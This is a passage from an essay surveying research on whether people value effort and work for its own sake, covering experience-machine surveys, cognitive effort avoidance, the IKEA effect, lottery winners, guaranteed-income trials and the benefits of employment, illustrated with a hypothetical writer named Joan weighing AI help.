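The third pill improves what people can do instead of how they feel. Its popularity supports the first view, that people want to do things themselves, but hedonists would take it too, because a person who functions better can expect to enjoy herself more, earn more and fall ill less often. Joan might use the pill to finish her novel, or to get through the payroll by lunchtime and spend the afternoon in the bath.

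Kelly Inglis (2021) asked people at a Chinese university to imagine a future in which every being that can feel is on a machine that provides constant pleasure, like a permanent heroin high, with no simulated world. Only 5.3% agreed that this was a good future that we should desire to achieve.

This is the lowest share in any of these studies, but Inglis's future lacks much more than contact with reality. Nobody in it seems to have a friend or write a book. People may have imagined that it would be boring, which the thought experiment rules out, or found it disgusting. The question is also about what everyone should aim for, and people may judge that by moral standards they wouldn't apply to their own lives. Someone could think it fine to spend a weekend on the machine and still think it would be terrible for everyone to stay on it forever.

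The table shows the share who chose the machine or its equivalent in each study, including those who chose to stay on it.

| Study | Who answered | The offer | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers (2014) | 79 students | Nozick's machine | 16% |
| Weijers (2014) | 77 students | A much more enjoyable life on the machine, for a stranger who has spent half his life there | 55% |
| De Brigard (2010) | 24 students | Staying on the machine, knowing nothing about real life | 46% |
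| De Brigard (2010) | 24 students | Staying, when real life is in Monaco | 50% |
| De Brigard (2010) | 24 students | Staying, when real life is in prison | 87% |
| De Brigard (2010), second study | Students | Staying, when real life is "not at all like" the present one | 59% |
| Smith (2011) | A varied group in two countries | Staying, when leaving means starting afresh | 71% |
| Weijers (2018) | 140 US online workers | A permanent place on a machine | 42% |
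| Weijers (2018) | 101 US online workers | The same, when friends and family have all plugged in | 68% |
| Rowland (2017) | 81 online workers | An equally happy life on the machine, for a stranger | 10% |
| Hindriks and Douven (2018) | Participants in two experiments | The machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven (2018) | Participants in two experiments | An experience pill | 53% |
| Hindriks and Douven (2018) | Participants in two experiments | A pill that improves functioning | 89% |
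| Inglis (2021) | People at a Chinese university | Permanent pleasure for everyone | 5.3% |

Even when people are simply offered a machine, the share ranges from 16% to 42%, probably in part because of the wording. The story that produced the 42% describes in detail how pleasant the machine is and asks what would be best for the respondent, while Nozick's story leaves people to imagine most of the pleasantness. None of these figures can be taken on its own as the share of people who care about reality.

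### When the goods are real

In his story about Boris, Weijers tells readers that on the machine they felt as if they were striving for their goals, "although you didn't really do these things". Rowland kept that sentence, so when 90% of his participants chose reality for Boris, some may have wanted him to have true beliefs or real friends, and others may have wanted him to do things himself. Most of them wrote that reality mattered in itself, but that doesn't show which of these they wanted, because doing something yourself is one way of being in contact with reality.

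None of these researchers asked about real results that people haven't worked for, such as a novel from Nozick's result machine or from an AI system. A researcher could adapt Rowland's story so that both of Boris's possible lives are real and include the same friends, books and dinners. In one life he writes the books and cooks the dinners himself, and in the other an AI system does both for him.

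If the two lives were equally happy, the freebie problem would come back. People might choose for Boris to write the books himself merely because he would lose nothing by it. The question would be more informative if writing them himself made him worse off, for instance by leaving him with worse books or twenty years of frustrating mornings. The researcher would also have to ask about his tax return separately, since hardly anybody is likely to think Boris should suffer in order to do that himself.

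The experiments are a little closer to the offer of a false memory of having written the novel, but that offer is much smaller than Nozick's. Joan would keep her brother, her job and the rest of her life, so most of the reasons people gave about their families wouldn't apply, and neither would the fear of a lifetime in a tank. She would also gain far less pleasure than the machine offers, so it is hard to predict from these figures whether more people would accept the false memory than the machine.

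The warning about the status quo does carry over to AI. Most people who now say they would refuse to live on what AI systems produce are used to earning a living, so they are comparing a life they know with one they have to imagine. A reversal test would be to ask people who had grown up living on what AI produces whether they wanted to give it up and go to work. They too might say no because they preferred the life they knew.

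## Is effort a cost people avoid or something they seek?

People who grew up living on what AI produces would miss work more if effort gives them something besides its results. There is good evidence that people avoid effort when they can, but also that they value things more after working on them, and it isn't obvious how both can be true.

### Choosing the easier task

In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed a "law of less work". If two actions bring the same reward equally often, an animal will gradually learn to choose the one that takes less work. Nearly all the evidence concerned physical work until *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (Kool, McGuire and colleagues, 2010) tested whether people also avoid hard thinking.

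In their first experiment, 43 people each chose between two decks of cards on a computer screen 500 times. Each card showed a blue or purple number. If it was blue, they had to say whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. One deck usually repeated the colour of the previous card, while the other changed it on 90% of turns, so people who kept choosing the second deck had to keep switching between the two questions, which takes concentration. The researchers didn't tell the participants about this difference.

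People chose the easier deck on 68% of turns, and 36 of the 43 chose it more than half the time. They weren't trying to finish early, since the researchers had told them the session would last an hour however fast they went. They probably weren't trying to please the researchers either. Twelve people said they hadn't noticed a difference between the decks, even after hearing about it, and those twelve still chose the easier deck 71% of the time.

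Participants might still have been avoiding mistakes rather than concentration. To check, Kool and colleagues looked at the 14 people who had made mistakes at a higher rate on the easier deck, and found that they still chose it 80% of the time. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people got fewer than 3% of the cards wrong, so someone who rarely tried the harder deck could easily have made no mistakes on it by luck and been counted among the 14. But people also preferred the less demanding option in the other five experiments, which used a range of tasks, and the researchers concluded that a wish to avoid errors couldn't fully explain this preference.

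Later researchers got similar results. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 people chose the easier option 65% of the time. Those with higher IQs did so slightly more often, which suggests that inability isn't the only reason people avoid demanding tasks. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, 46 of 50 people favoured the easier task. But not everyone prefers the easier option. In *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making*, people were fairly indifferent when the two tasks were close in difficulty, and some preferred the harder one. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, some people occasionally chose the harder task, especially when they stood to earn more.

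None of these tasks produces anything that people care about. Choosing between the two decks is like Joan choosing between two versions of her tax return, and we would expect her to pick the easier one. Because people don't aspire to sort 500 numbers, the experiments tell us much less about whether she would want to skip writing her novel.

### Subtracting the cost of effort

Researchers who think of effort as a cost often use a simple formula:

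value = reward − cost of effort

Suppose a shop offers Joan $40 to sort its receipts or $60 to untangle its old tax records, and either job would take an afternoon. If she would give up $10 to avoid the effort of sorting receipts and $35 to avoid the effort of untangling the records, the first job is worth $30 to her and the second only $25, so she sorts the receipts. If the shop raised its offer for the records to $65, she wouldn't mind which job she did, and above that she would switch. Researchers can use the point at which she switches to infer that the cost of effort is $25 higher for the harder job, even though they can't observe that cost directly.

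This reduction in value is known as *effort discounting*. Researchers disagree about whether effort takes a fixed amount off a reward's value or shrinks it by a proportion. If the amount is fixed, climbing a hill takes the same amount off the value of the money at the top, whether it is $5 or $500. In *Using metabolic energy to quantify the subjective value of physical effort*, researchers analysed people's breath to measure how much energy they used to make a movement. A fixed reduction fitted the choices of 17 of the 20 people better than a proportional one.

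An AI system that does a task equally well for free keeps the reward the same and removes the effort. According to the formula, Joan should hand over everything, including the novel. If she wouldn't, either she wants a different reward, such as having written the book herself, or effort isn't only a cost.

### Whether hard thinking feels bad

Choosing the easier deck doesn't show that the harder one feels unpleasant. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) examined feelings by combining 170 studies that used the NASA Task Load Index. This questionnaire asks people who have just finished a task how much effort it took and how frustrated they felt, among other things. The studies covered 358 tasks and 4,670 people in 29 countries, including health workers, soldiers and students.

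Simply Psychology's *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Association Between Mental Effort and Negative Affect* reports that people's frustration rose by 0.85 points on average for every extra point of effort a task took. David and colleagues tested whether 15 characteristics of the people and the tasks, such as education and feedback, changed this relationship. Only the study's location made a difference, with effort feeling somewhat less unpleasant in studies from Asia. They suggest that mental effort is inherently unpleasant.

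Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, call this conclusion premature. They argue that the question about effort measures how difficult a task is, rather than how intensely people are thinking. If Joan uses badly designed payroll software, she may report both effort and frustration, but the software could have caused both. They also point out that the 170 studies may not have included any thinking that people started of their own accord, as Joan does in her mornings at her desk.

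How people feel about effort may depend a great deal on who decides to make it. In *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports*, people tended to feel worse when a task had required more effort of them, but better when they had chosen to put more in. People may speak well of their effort because they chose to make it, so this finding calls for some caution. Effort and discomfort can also have different effects. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, people found a memory task both effortful and uncomfortable, but only the discomfort predicted their willingness to repeat it.

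Millions of people play chess, which is odd if thinking is unpleasant. Erik Bijleveld, one of the researchers on the meta-analysis, told Radboud University's *Thinking hard ‘hurts’* that people do puzzles for the reward rather than because they enjoy the mental effort. On this account, the pleasure of solving a Sudoku outweighs the unpleasantness of working on it. But a Sudoku that was already complete wouldn't give them the same pleasure, so even if Bijleveld is right, an AI system that took away the effort would often take away the reward too. The false memory of having written a novel would be an exception, since it would give Joan the pleasure of succeeding without the work.

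### What people pay for things they made

The best-known evidence that effort adds value comes from *The IKEA effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2011). Some students assembled a plain storage box, while others received the same box already assembled. Each student then bid for the box. The researchers drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box at that price. Students therefore did best by bidding exactly what the box was worth to them, since a lower bid wouldn't reduce the price.

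The students who had built their boxes bid 63% more than the others. The table shows the average bids in this and three other experiments. In the Lego experiment, each person instead bid against a partner for both their sets, and the higher bidder paid their own bid.

| What people did | Bid on their own | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Assembled an IKEA box | $0.78 | $0.48, from people given an assembled box |
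| Folded an origami frog or crane | $0.23 | $0.05, from others for the same origami; $0.27, from others for experts' origami |
| Built a Lego set | $0.84 | $0.42, for a partner's set |
| Built a Lego set and took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29, for a partner's set |
| Received a ready-made Lego set | $0.32 | $0.26, for a partner's set |
| Assembled another IKEA box | $1.46 | $0.59, from people who had to stop two steps before the end |

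The people who made the origami valued their work almost as highly as an expert's, while everyone else saw it as nearly worthless. The makers did not realise that others would value it less. In a further group of 14, people bid an average of 19 cents for their own cranes and guessed that other students would bid 21.

The Lego results show that effort alone wasn't enough to make people value their sets more. People who had built a set and taken it apart had spent more time on it and handled it more than people who had only built one, but they bid about half as much. The difference between their bids for their own set and their partner's was not statistically significant. This is striking because Lego is meant to be taken apart, and they could have rebuilt the set in a few minutes. The people with unfinished boxes also had every piece they needed to finish them.

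All these products were cheap, and most of the people were students. The researchers also assigned them to build things, so we don't know how many would have chosen to. A student might have been glad to skip the work and get an assembled box, even though she would have valued it more if she had built it. The experiments show how people see their work after they finish it, but Joan has to decide before she starts.

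Experiments with children raise a further doubt about whether effort is what matters. Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood (2018), in *When and how does labour lead to love?*, found that children start to value their own creations more highly at around five. But five- and six-year-olds didn't value their creations more when they had put in more effort. They seemed to care about having made the thing themselves. If adults are similar, Joan could get plenty of help with her novel and still prize it, as long as she felt that she had written it.

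### Being busy and doing nothing

Another reason to make an effort is that the alternative may be dull. For *Idleness aversion and the need for justifiable busyness* (2010), Christopher Hsee, Adelle Yang and Liangyan Wang studied volunteers who had to wait 15 minutes between two surveys. The volunteers could hand in the first survey nearby and sit out the wait, or walk to a more distant place and back, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *To Make One Happy, Make One Busy*. They would get a piece of candy either way.

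When both places offered the same candy, people tended to stay put, but more of them walked when the candies were different. According to Scientific American, it made no difference which candy was at which place, so people apparently wanted an excuse to walk, not a particular candy. In another experiment, most people sat idle rather than take a bracelet apart and rebuild it exactly as it was, but they were more willing to do it if they could rearrange the beads.

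The people who walked reported feeling happier afterwards than those who sat. That could be because cheerful people are more likely to go for a walk, so the researchers ran another version in which they told some people to walk and others to sit. The walkers were still happier, but the fresh air and things to look at might have cheered them up, rather than the effort.

*The Paradox of Idleness*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that people also expected to be happier if they were active, but would have felt foolish walking for no reason. So someone can choose to do nothing even when she thinks she would be happier doing something. If AI took away most of people's practical reasons for effort, some people might stay idle even though they would be happier being active.

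Hsee and colleagues therefore see a case for tricking people into activity. According to the British Psychological Society, they suggest that governments could make idle citizens happier by having them build useless bridges, and they add that some airports have already lengthened the walk to the luggage carousel to shorten the wait there. The walk has a real purpose, since it gets passengers to their luggage, but building the bridges would make people happier only until they learned that the bridges were useless. They might then feel much like Suits's utopians, who couldn't bear to learn that their work was only a game.

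Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Just Think*, left people alone in a bare room for 6 to 15 minutes with nothing to do but think. Many of them disliked it. In one study, people could also give themselves an electric shock, which they had tried beforehand and said they would pay to avoid. Twelve of 18 men and 6 of 24 women shocked themselves at least once during the 15 minutes.

This isn't evidence that people like effort, since pressing a button takes hardly any, though it is sometimes taken as proof that they can't stand doing nothing. Entertaining oneself with only thoughts may be harder, in which case some people chose pain to avoid thinking. Buttrick and colleagues (2019) later found that people in 11 countries enjoyed ordinary solitary activities, such as reading and watching television, more than thinking for pleasure. Such activities would presumably still be available to people whom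 AI provided for.

Wu, Ferguson and Inzlicht (2023), in *Do Humans Prefer Cognitive Effort Over Doing Nothing?*, ran a closer test by offering people a choice between a demanding task and no task. Across a series of experiments, they found little sign that people consistently avoided the demanding task. Kool's participants had to do a task whichever deck they chose, so people may prefer an easy task to a hard one and still find the hard one no worse than staring at a screen.

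### Animals that work for free food

In 1963 Glen Jensen reported that rats would press a bar to get food even when they had a dish of the same food in the cage. Psychologists call this *contrafreeloading*. Many species do it, as Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola note in *The Effort Paradox* (2018), though domestic cats mostly don't.

The animals may work for food partly to gather information, as Inglis, Forkman and Lazarus proposed in a 1997 review. A rat that keeps checking the bar knows whether it still produces food, which would be useful if the free food ran out. Animals also choose to work less often when they are hungrier or the work is harder, so the behavior looks more like exploration than a desire for effort.

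It is doubtful whether people do the same. Norton and colleagues mention a possible example, farm holidays on which guests pay to harvest the food they eat. But these holidays last only a few days, and most guests presumably go back to buying their food at a supermarket.

### The effort paradox

Inzlicht and colleagues use the term *effort paradox* to describe how people both avoid effort and value it. Both can be true because the same activity can have drawbacks and benefits. Effort might make the result more valuable, as with the boxes, or it might be rewarding in itself, whatever the result.

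They express this by adding to the usual formula. Slightly simplified, it says:

expected value = (chance of success × value of the result) + reward of the effort − cost of the effort

If effort makes the result more valuable, the result's value goes up in proportion to the effort. If effort is rewarding in itself, the second term goes up instead. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a finished novel is worth 100 to Joan, an unfinished one is worth nothing, and the effort of writing it subtracts 60. She has an 80% chance of finishing. An AI system would certainly finish it, with no effort from her.

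- If effort is only a cost, writing the novel herself is worth 0.8 × 100 − 60 = 20.
- If her effort makes the finished novel worth 300 to her, writing it is worth 0.8 × 300 − 60 = 180.
- If the effort itself gives her a reward of 160, writing it is worth 0.8 × 100 + 160 − 60 = 180.

With these numbers, either of the last two reasons would lead Joan to write the book herself, so nobody watching her could tell which one she had. But suppose she learns she has only a 10% chance of finishing.

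| | 80% chance of finishing | 10% chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Effort is only a cost | 20 | −50 |
| Effort makes the finished book worth more | 180 | −30 |
| Effort is rewarding in itself | 180 | 110 |
| An AI system writes the book | 100 | 100 |

Once success becomes unlikely, she should take the AI system's book if she cares about having a finished one, and carry on if she enjoys the effort. Researchers could distinguish the two motives by seeing who keeps going at that point. Norton's bids fit the idea that effort makes the result worth more, since the extra value disappeared when people had nothing finished to show for their work.

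Inzlicht and colleagues find more evidence for that version than for effort being rewarding in itself, but they think both occur. Mountaineers say they value climbing because it is so hard. People also differ in *need for cognition*, which is how much they seek out and enjoy hard thinking. Those who score high need less incentive to take on a demanding task. Joan may love difficult sentences while her friend, who hates sitting at a desk, does not, and a single figure for what "people" want would hide that difference.

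### Rival explanations

There are at least four explanations for why people value what they have worked for, and each has different implications for whether to let AI do the work.

The oldest explanation is that people justify their effort afterwards. In Aronson and Mills's 1959 experiment, women went through a severe initiation, a mild one or none before joining a discussion group, and those who had the severe one liked the group best. Presumably they didn't want to think they had suffered for nothing. Consistent with this, people are less likely to inflate the value of a task if they were paid well for it, because the pay already explains why they did it. If this is the only explanation, Joan's extra fondness for a book she had written would be a kind of consolation that she wouldn't need if she had never struggled.

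But justification can't fully explain why people value effort. Rats, starlings and even locusts also prefer food that followed hard work, and locusts are unlikely to be justifying their effort. These animals may find food better when they are tired and hungry. People also sometimes value effort before making any, when they have no past effort to justify. Inzlicht and colleagues describe studies in which people gave more to a charity when the fundraiser was a five-mile run than when it was a picnic.

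A second explanation is that finishing something difficult shows people that they are competent. This can explain the Lego and the unfinished boxes better than justification can. Someone who builds a set and takes it apart has made more effort than someone who only builds it, and so has more to justify, but she no longer has anything to show for it. Mochon, Norton and Ariely tested the idea in a follow-up, *Bolstering and restoring feelings of competence via the IKEA effect* (2012). People valued their creations less if their sense of self had just been affirmed in another way, and were keener to make things themselves if it had been threatened. If people want to feel competent, another difficult project would do as well for Joan as the novel.

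A third explanation is training. If hard work keeps leading to rewards, effort may itself start to feel rewarding, or at least less unpleasant. The psychologist Robert Eisenberger called this *learned industriousness*. In one of his experiments, described by David and colleagues, five rats had to run along an alley and back five times for each reward, while another five had to do it only once. The first group later worked harder at pressing a lever. Students and children rewarded for difficult tasks also persisted longer at unrelated ones. This is the best evidence for training, because the later tasks were new and the animals and people had no earlier work on them to justify. However, the rat studies measured behaviour rather than feelings, so they don't show that the effort had become pleasant.

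If people learn to like effort because it is rewarded, children who grow up with AI providing everything might never learn to like it. That would support the hedonists' suggestion that the wish to strive is a habit formed under scarcity. Sport and schoolwork could still teach them to like effort, since both reward it even in wealthy families.

Finally, people may make an effort only because they want the product. Someone may bake her own bread because she likes the taste, and would stop if a shop sold the same loaf. This must explain a lot of effort, and it fits a view that Neuroscience News reports, that people avoid wasted effort rather than effort in general. But wanting the product can't explain the first IKEA experiment, in which everyone bid for the same kind of box. No single experiment separates all four explanations, and more than one could be true of the same person at once.

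It may also matter who benefits. In *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self*, effort seemed to make people value a reward more afterwards when they had earned it for themselves, but not when they had earned it for someone else. This is some evidence against the idea that people want to be useful. But the effort earned money for another person rather than meeting a need, and someone may well enjoy cooking dinner for their brother more than earning $5 for a stranger. The researchers also suggest that the result might be different for a friend or relative.

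### Absorbed at work and wishing to be elsewhere

Psychologists call complete absorption in a challenging activity *flow*. For *Optimal Experience in Work and Leisure* (1989), Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Judith LeFevre gave 78 workers pagers that went off at random times for a week. Each time, the workers wrote down what they were doing and how they felt. The researchers counted them as in flow when both the challenge and their own skill were higher than usual. By that measure, the workers were in flow much more often at work than in their free time, but they were also more likely to wish they were doing something else when they were at work.

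One interpretation is that people are wrong about what they enjoy and would miss their jobs more than they expect. People also want things other than flow, and after a challenging day they might reasonably want to be bored for a while. They have to be at work, too, and people seem to mind effort more when somebody else requires it. Present bias, which gives extra weight to immediate burdens, could also play a part. If Joan is absorbed in a payroll problem but wishes she were at home with her novel, she may prefer one absorbing activity to another.

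Becoming absorbed in a task can also make it stop feeling like effort. *When do we experience effort?* gives the example of someone who reads a difficult book for her book club when she could be watching television. At first she values the book at 10 and television at 5, and reading feels like work. Half an hour later, she is enjoying the book so much that its value has risen to 15. Television is still worth 5, so she is giving up as much as before, but she no longer notices any effort. If she had read an AI summary instead, she would have avoided the difficult first half-hour but missed the enjoyment that followed.

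### Pride in work done with AI

Bijleveld expects AI to spare people a lot of annoying mental work without making their lives more enjoyable, because results that take less effort will feel less rewarding. This is his opinion rather than a finding of the meta-analysis. Experiments give some evidence that people feel less attached to what they write with AI.

In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2024), Draxler and colleagues had people produce short personal texts with different amounts of help from a language model. People mostly didn't feel they owned the text the model had written, but they tended not to credit the AI publicly as its author. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text. Making the model imitate their style didn't have the same effect, so their part in the writing seems to have mattered, rather than whether the result sounded like them.

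In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2025) ran a test closer to Joan's case. People either wrote a short story themselves or wrote a prompt for an AI system to turn into one. Those who had to write longer prompts felt the story was more their own, and their comments suggested they had thought harder about it and added more of the plot. The benefit levelled off once the prompt was about three-quarters as long as the story, when using AI saved little writing.

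People also feel less ownership of their writing when they use AI for something they didn't especially want to write. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to write essays with a language model, with a search engine or with neither. Those who used the model felt the least ownership of their essays, and those who used neither felt the most. This may not be a loss for a student who has a dull essay to hand in.

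Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that people did better work with generative AI, but felt less motivated and more bored when they moved on to a different task without it. This could be a problem for the view that AI should do the chores and leave people their pursuits. If Joan spends the day approving an AI system's payroll work, she might find it harder to work on her novel in the evening. However, the experiments were short, and Joan cares far more about her novel than the participants did about their assigned tasks.

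Most of these results concern feelings of ownership, and people can feel that something isn't quite theirs and still be very pleased to have it. Norton's method would better measure how much they value it. Researchers could ask people to write a story alone, write one with an AI editor, or request one from an AI with a one-line prompt, and then bid to keep it. If competence matters most, people should bid nearly as much for the edited story as for the one they wrote alone, provided they made the difficult decisions themselves.

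Such an experiment would still leave out the fact that AI makes the easy option always available. In the charity studies, people gave more for a run than for a picnic when they considered the run by itself. But they were less willing to take part in a strenuous fundraiser if there was an obvious way to raise money for the same cause without the effort. Joan may feel the same about the ferry strike once she knows an AI system could finish the book tonight. People still play chess despite the machines, but Joan's case is different because she wants the book, while chess players never wanted the machine's moves.

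## What people do when they no longer need to work

The experiments on effort mostly lasted an hour or less, and the researchers chose the tasks. Lottery winners and retired people have years to fill and can decide how to fill them. They are among the closest real examples of people being provided for, and their choices show whether people stop working when they can afford to. Researchers have also studied whether stopping work leaves them better off.

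### Lottery winners

Chan and colleagues report that in several studies of US and Swedish lottery winners, 85% to 89% kept working after they won. They take this as a sign that people value work for more than the money, but that only follows if the winners could have afforded to stop.

Suppose Joan earns $50,000 a year in payroll and wins $400,000, which is about the average prize in the Swedish study. She invests it at 3% a year after inflation and spends it evenly over 30 years. That gives her:

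yearly income = prize × 0.03 ÷ (1 − 1.03⁻³⁰) = $400,000 × 0.051 = about $20,400

This is only two-fifths of her salary, so she would probably keep working even if she hated payroll. In one of the US studies, the average prize was $7.2 million, which by the same calculation gives about $367,000 a year, more than seven times her salary. If she kept working after winning that much, it would be hard to believe she was doing it for the pay. The US study is therefore much better evidence that people want to work.

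The US winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average, compared with about $7.2 million for all the winners in that study. If 85% kept working, the other 15% must have won about $18.5 million on average, because 0.85 × 5.2 + 0.15 × 18.5 is roughly 7.2. So people seem more likely to stop working after a very large win. A few enormous jackpots could also have pulled up both averages, in which case many of those who kept working may have won far less than $5.2 million.

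Lottery winners were more likely to keep working if work was central to their identity or their job was already rewarding. Older winners were more likely to retire, which makes sense because their winnings had to cover fewer years.

Winners tended to work less rather than quit. Many of the Swedish winners took unpaid leave for a few weeks at a time, and others cut their hours. Over a lifetime, winners give up wages equal to about 11% of their unearned income to have more leisure. For Joan's $400,000, that would be $44,000, or less than one year's salary, spread over the rest of her working life.

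British workers also seem to want less work rather than none. The Irish Times' *No, people have not fallen out of love with work* (2026) reports that a growing share would prefer to work less than full time, while the share who would prefer not to work at all has stayed at 4%. Having less control over their jobs may explain this as much as a love of leisure does. In 1992, 62% of British workers said they had a great deal of discretion over which tasks they did and how, but by 2024 only 34% did.

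### Leaving for a guaranteed salary

A much larger share of people say they would quit if they lost no income by doing so. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) analyses a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, which the research organisation More in Common ran with support from Google DeepMind. Most of the workers said they would leave their job if a guaranteed income matched their present salary. One-fifth said they would stay even if it paid 120% of their salary.

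The method, which Jacobs calls an auction, is meant to find the lowest guaranteed income for which each person would leave their job. The offers are percentages of the person's current salary, in steps of ten points, up to 120%. If Joan earns $50,000 and would refuse 70% of it but leave for 80%, her price is 80%, or $40,000. If she would refuse even 120% ($60,000), the survey can't show whether she would accept $70,000 or refuse any amount.

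The auction also shows how strongly people are attached to their jobs. Jacobs sorted the workers by what they mainly valued about their work. About a third were *intrinsic* workers, who valued things like purpose, learning and contributing to society, and 26% were *transactional* workers, who valued the pay and benefits. The rest cared most about community or status. The median price was 80% of salary for intrinsic workers and 70% for transactional ones. After Jacobs adjusted for income, occupation and other differences, the average gap was only about two percentage points, or five to six once he accounted for people who refused every offer.

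Many people who value their work for its own sake would still take a pay cut to leave it. Most respondents (81%) were satisfied with their jobs, but someone can be satisfied with a job and still prefer to have her days free. The people who wouldn't leave for 120% of their current pay are the clearest evidence of attachment to a job, because they turned down both free time and extra money. They made up 21% of low earners and 22% of high earners, so this attachment isn't confined to people with well-paid careers.

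These answers probably differ from the lottery results mainly because the survey's guaranteed income came with a condition. Joan would get it only if she left her job, but she would keep a lottery prize whether or not she worked.

| Offer to Joan | Yearly income if she stays in her job | Yearly income if she leaves | What leaving costs her |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $400,000 prize | $70,400 | $20,400 | $50,000 |
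| A $7.2 million prize | $417,000 | $367,000 | $50,000 |
| 80% of her salary | $50,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| 100% of her salary | $50,000 | $50,000 | Nothing |
| 120% of her salary | $50,000 | $60,000 | She gains $10,000 |

Joan could sensibly keep her job after winning $400,000 and accept a guaranteed income of 80% of her salary. This explains the multimillionaires' choices much less well, because another $50,000 would make little difference to them.

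The lottery winners also made real choices, whereas it is easy to say in a survey that you would resign. Someone who really resigns may struggle to get her job back, and her current job has the advantage of being familiar. People can also leave a job and still put effort into other things. Joan, for example, might leave payroll for 80% of her salary and then work harder than ever on the ferry strike. Jacobs also asked people what they would do if they had the income but could no longer do their job. Those who valued their work for reasons other than money were more likely to say they would volunteer or do something else resembling work.

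How researchers describe the alternative also matters. TIME's *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (2026) reports that 52% of more than 1,000 people polled in 60 countries preferred guaranteed jobs to a guaranteed income. But Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* explains that the jobs on offer came with shorter hours and better conditions, which may have been what some people were choosing.

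### A thousand dollars a month

In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) gave an income to randomly chosen low-income Americans aged 21 to 40 and tracked how they spent their time, which neither the lottery studies nor the survey did. For three years, 1,000 people received $1,000 a month with no conditions, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payment raised household incomes by about 40%.

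Those who got the larger payment worked about 1.4 fewer hours a week than the others, or about 12 minutes less a day. They were also 3.9 percentage points less likely to have a job. According to Pathways to Work, a US government database, only 58% of participants had been employed, so the average combines people who cut their hours with people who put off finding work. The participants' partners reduced their hours by about as much as the participants did. For every dollar a household received, it earned about 29 cents less.

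To find out how people used the extra time, the researchers had them record their days in 15-minute blocks on a phone app. Leisure increased the most. People also spent a little more time on their finances and on travel other than commuting. They didn't spend noticeably more time on childcare, exercise, looking for work or improving themselves, and the study was large enough to rule out even small increases. More of them were interested in starting a business, but there was no clear sign that more of them started one.

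This is disappointing for anyone who, like Russell, expects people to fill their free time with pursuits. However, the result reveals little about how active participants' leisure was. Joan would presumably record an hour of writing as leisure, just as a friend would record an hour of television. It would also be hard to make much progress on a novel in 12 minutes a day. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026) found only limited changes in how participants' households divided their work, so the money doesn't seem to have freed many of them from chores.

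People who received the larger payment reported higher wellbeing in the first year, but by the second year their reported wellbeing was no higher than the comparison group's. Few people would give up a career for payments that would end after three years and were too small to live on comfortably. In two other US trials, which paid about $333 and $400 a month, researchers found no significant effect on employment.

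*Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (Economic Security Project, 2026) argues that cash strengthens employment. It draws on more than 40 US programmes, but its evidence includes participants' own accounts and studies without random assignment. Vivalt and colleagues' trial is better evidence of the money's effect, at least for people on low incomes. It suggests that most people given a modest income keep working much as before.

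### Paid work in a refugee camp

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people are better off with a job than with the same amount of money for no work. The researchers offered paid work to some of 745 people in refugee camps in Bangladesh, gave others a weekly sum of equal value without any work, and gave a third group neither. The work improved people's psychological wellbeing substantially more than the cash did. When asked, 66% of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay.

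This is some of the strongest evidence that work can be good for people apart from the money, and that people know it. These workers were also far more attached to their work than the people in Jacobs's survey, only a fifth of whom would turn down a larger income to keep their jobs. The most likely reason is that the refugees had little else to do, since Bangladesh largely barred them from ordinary jobs. Joan has a brother, a kitchen and an unfinished novel, so she might not miss work nearly as much. Some of the refugees may also have hoped that working for free would lead to more paid work.

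### What a job provides besides pay

In 1981 the social psychologist Marie Jahoda tried to explain why losing a job harms people in ways that money doesn't fully repair. People take jobs to earn a living, which she called the *manifest* benefit of work. But jobs also provide five *latent* benefits that people don't usually seek when they take a job: a structure for the day, contact with others, status and identity, regular activity, and a part in some shared purpose. She thought unemployed people suffered mainly because they lost these latent benefits.

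David Fryer replied in 1986 that the main problem with unemployment was the loss of income. Someone who doesn't know whether she can pay the rent can't plan for next year and has less control over her life. On his account, an unemployed person may stay at home all day because going out costs money, rather than because she needs an employer to organise her time.

A guaranteed income would remove most of the harm of losing a job if Fryer's theory is right, but if Jahoda's is right, people would still lack much of what a job provides.

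Chan and colleagues describe a study of unemployed Australians in which Creed and Macintyre compared the two theories. Financial strain was the strongest predictor of how people were doing, as Fryer would expect, but three of Jahoda's benefits, shown in the last column of the table, also mattered. The middle columns show how Joan might fare if she gave up payroll work to write at home.

| Latent benefit | In Joan's payroll job | If she writes at home | Did it predict wellbeing in the Australian study? |
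|---|---|---|---|
| Time structure | She has deadlines every month | Only if she sets her own hours | Yes |
| Social contact | She sees her colleagues | Very little | No |
| Status and identity | She is the person who runs the payroll | Perhaps, once she has a book to show | Yes |
| Regular activity | There is always something to process | Plenty | No |
| Collective purpose | She helps to get everyone paid | Little, unless others are waiting for the book | Yes |

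Joan would keep her regular activity, but could easily lose the three benefits that mattered most in the study. She could replace them by, for example, joining a writers' group with deadlines, though she would have to arrange that herself. We shouldn't rely too much on this study, because its data come from a single point in time. People who already feel low may find it harder to structure their day, so a lack of structure could result from low wellbeing as well as cause it.

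Other studies support the finding about social contact. In Europe, unemployed people don't necessarily see less of their friends and family, and in some cases they are more likely than others to be among the most sociable. But they are less involved in clubs and go on fewer expensive outings, apparently in large part because they are short of money.

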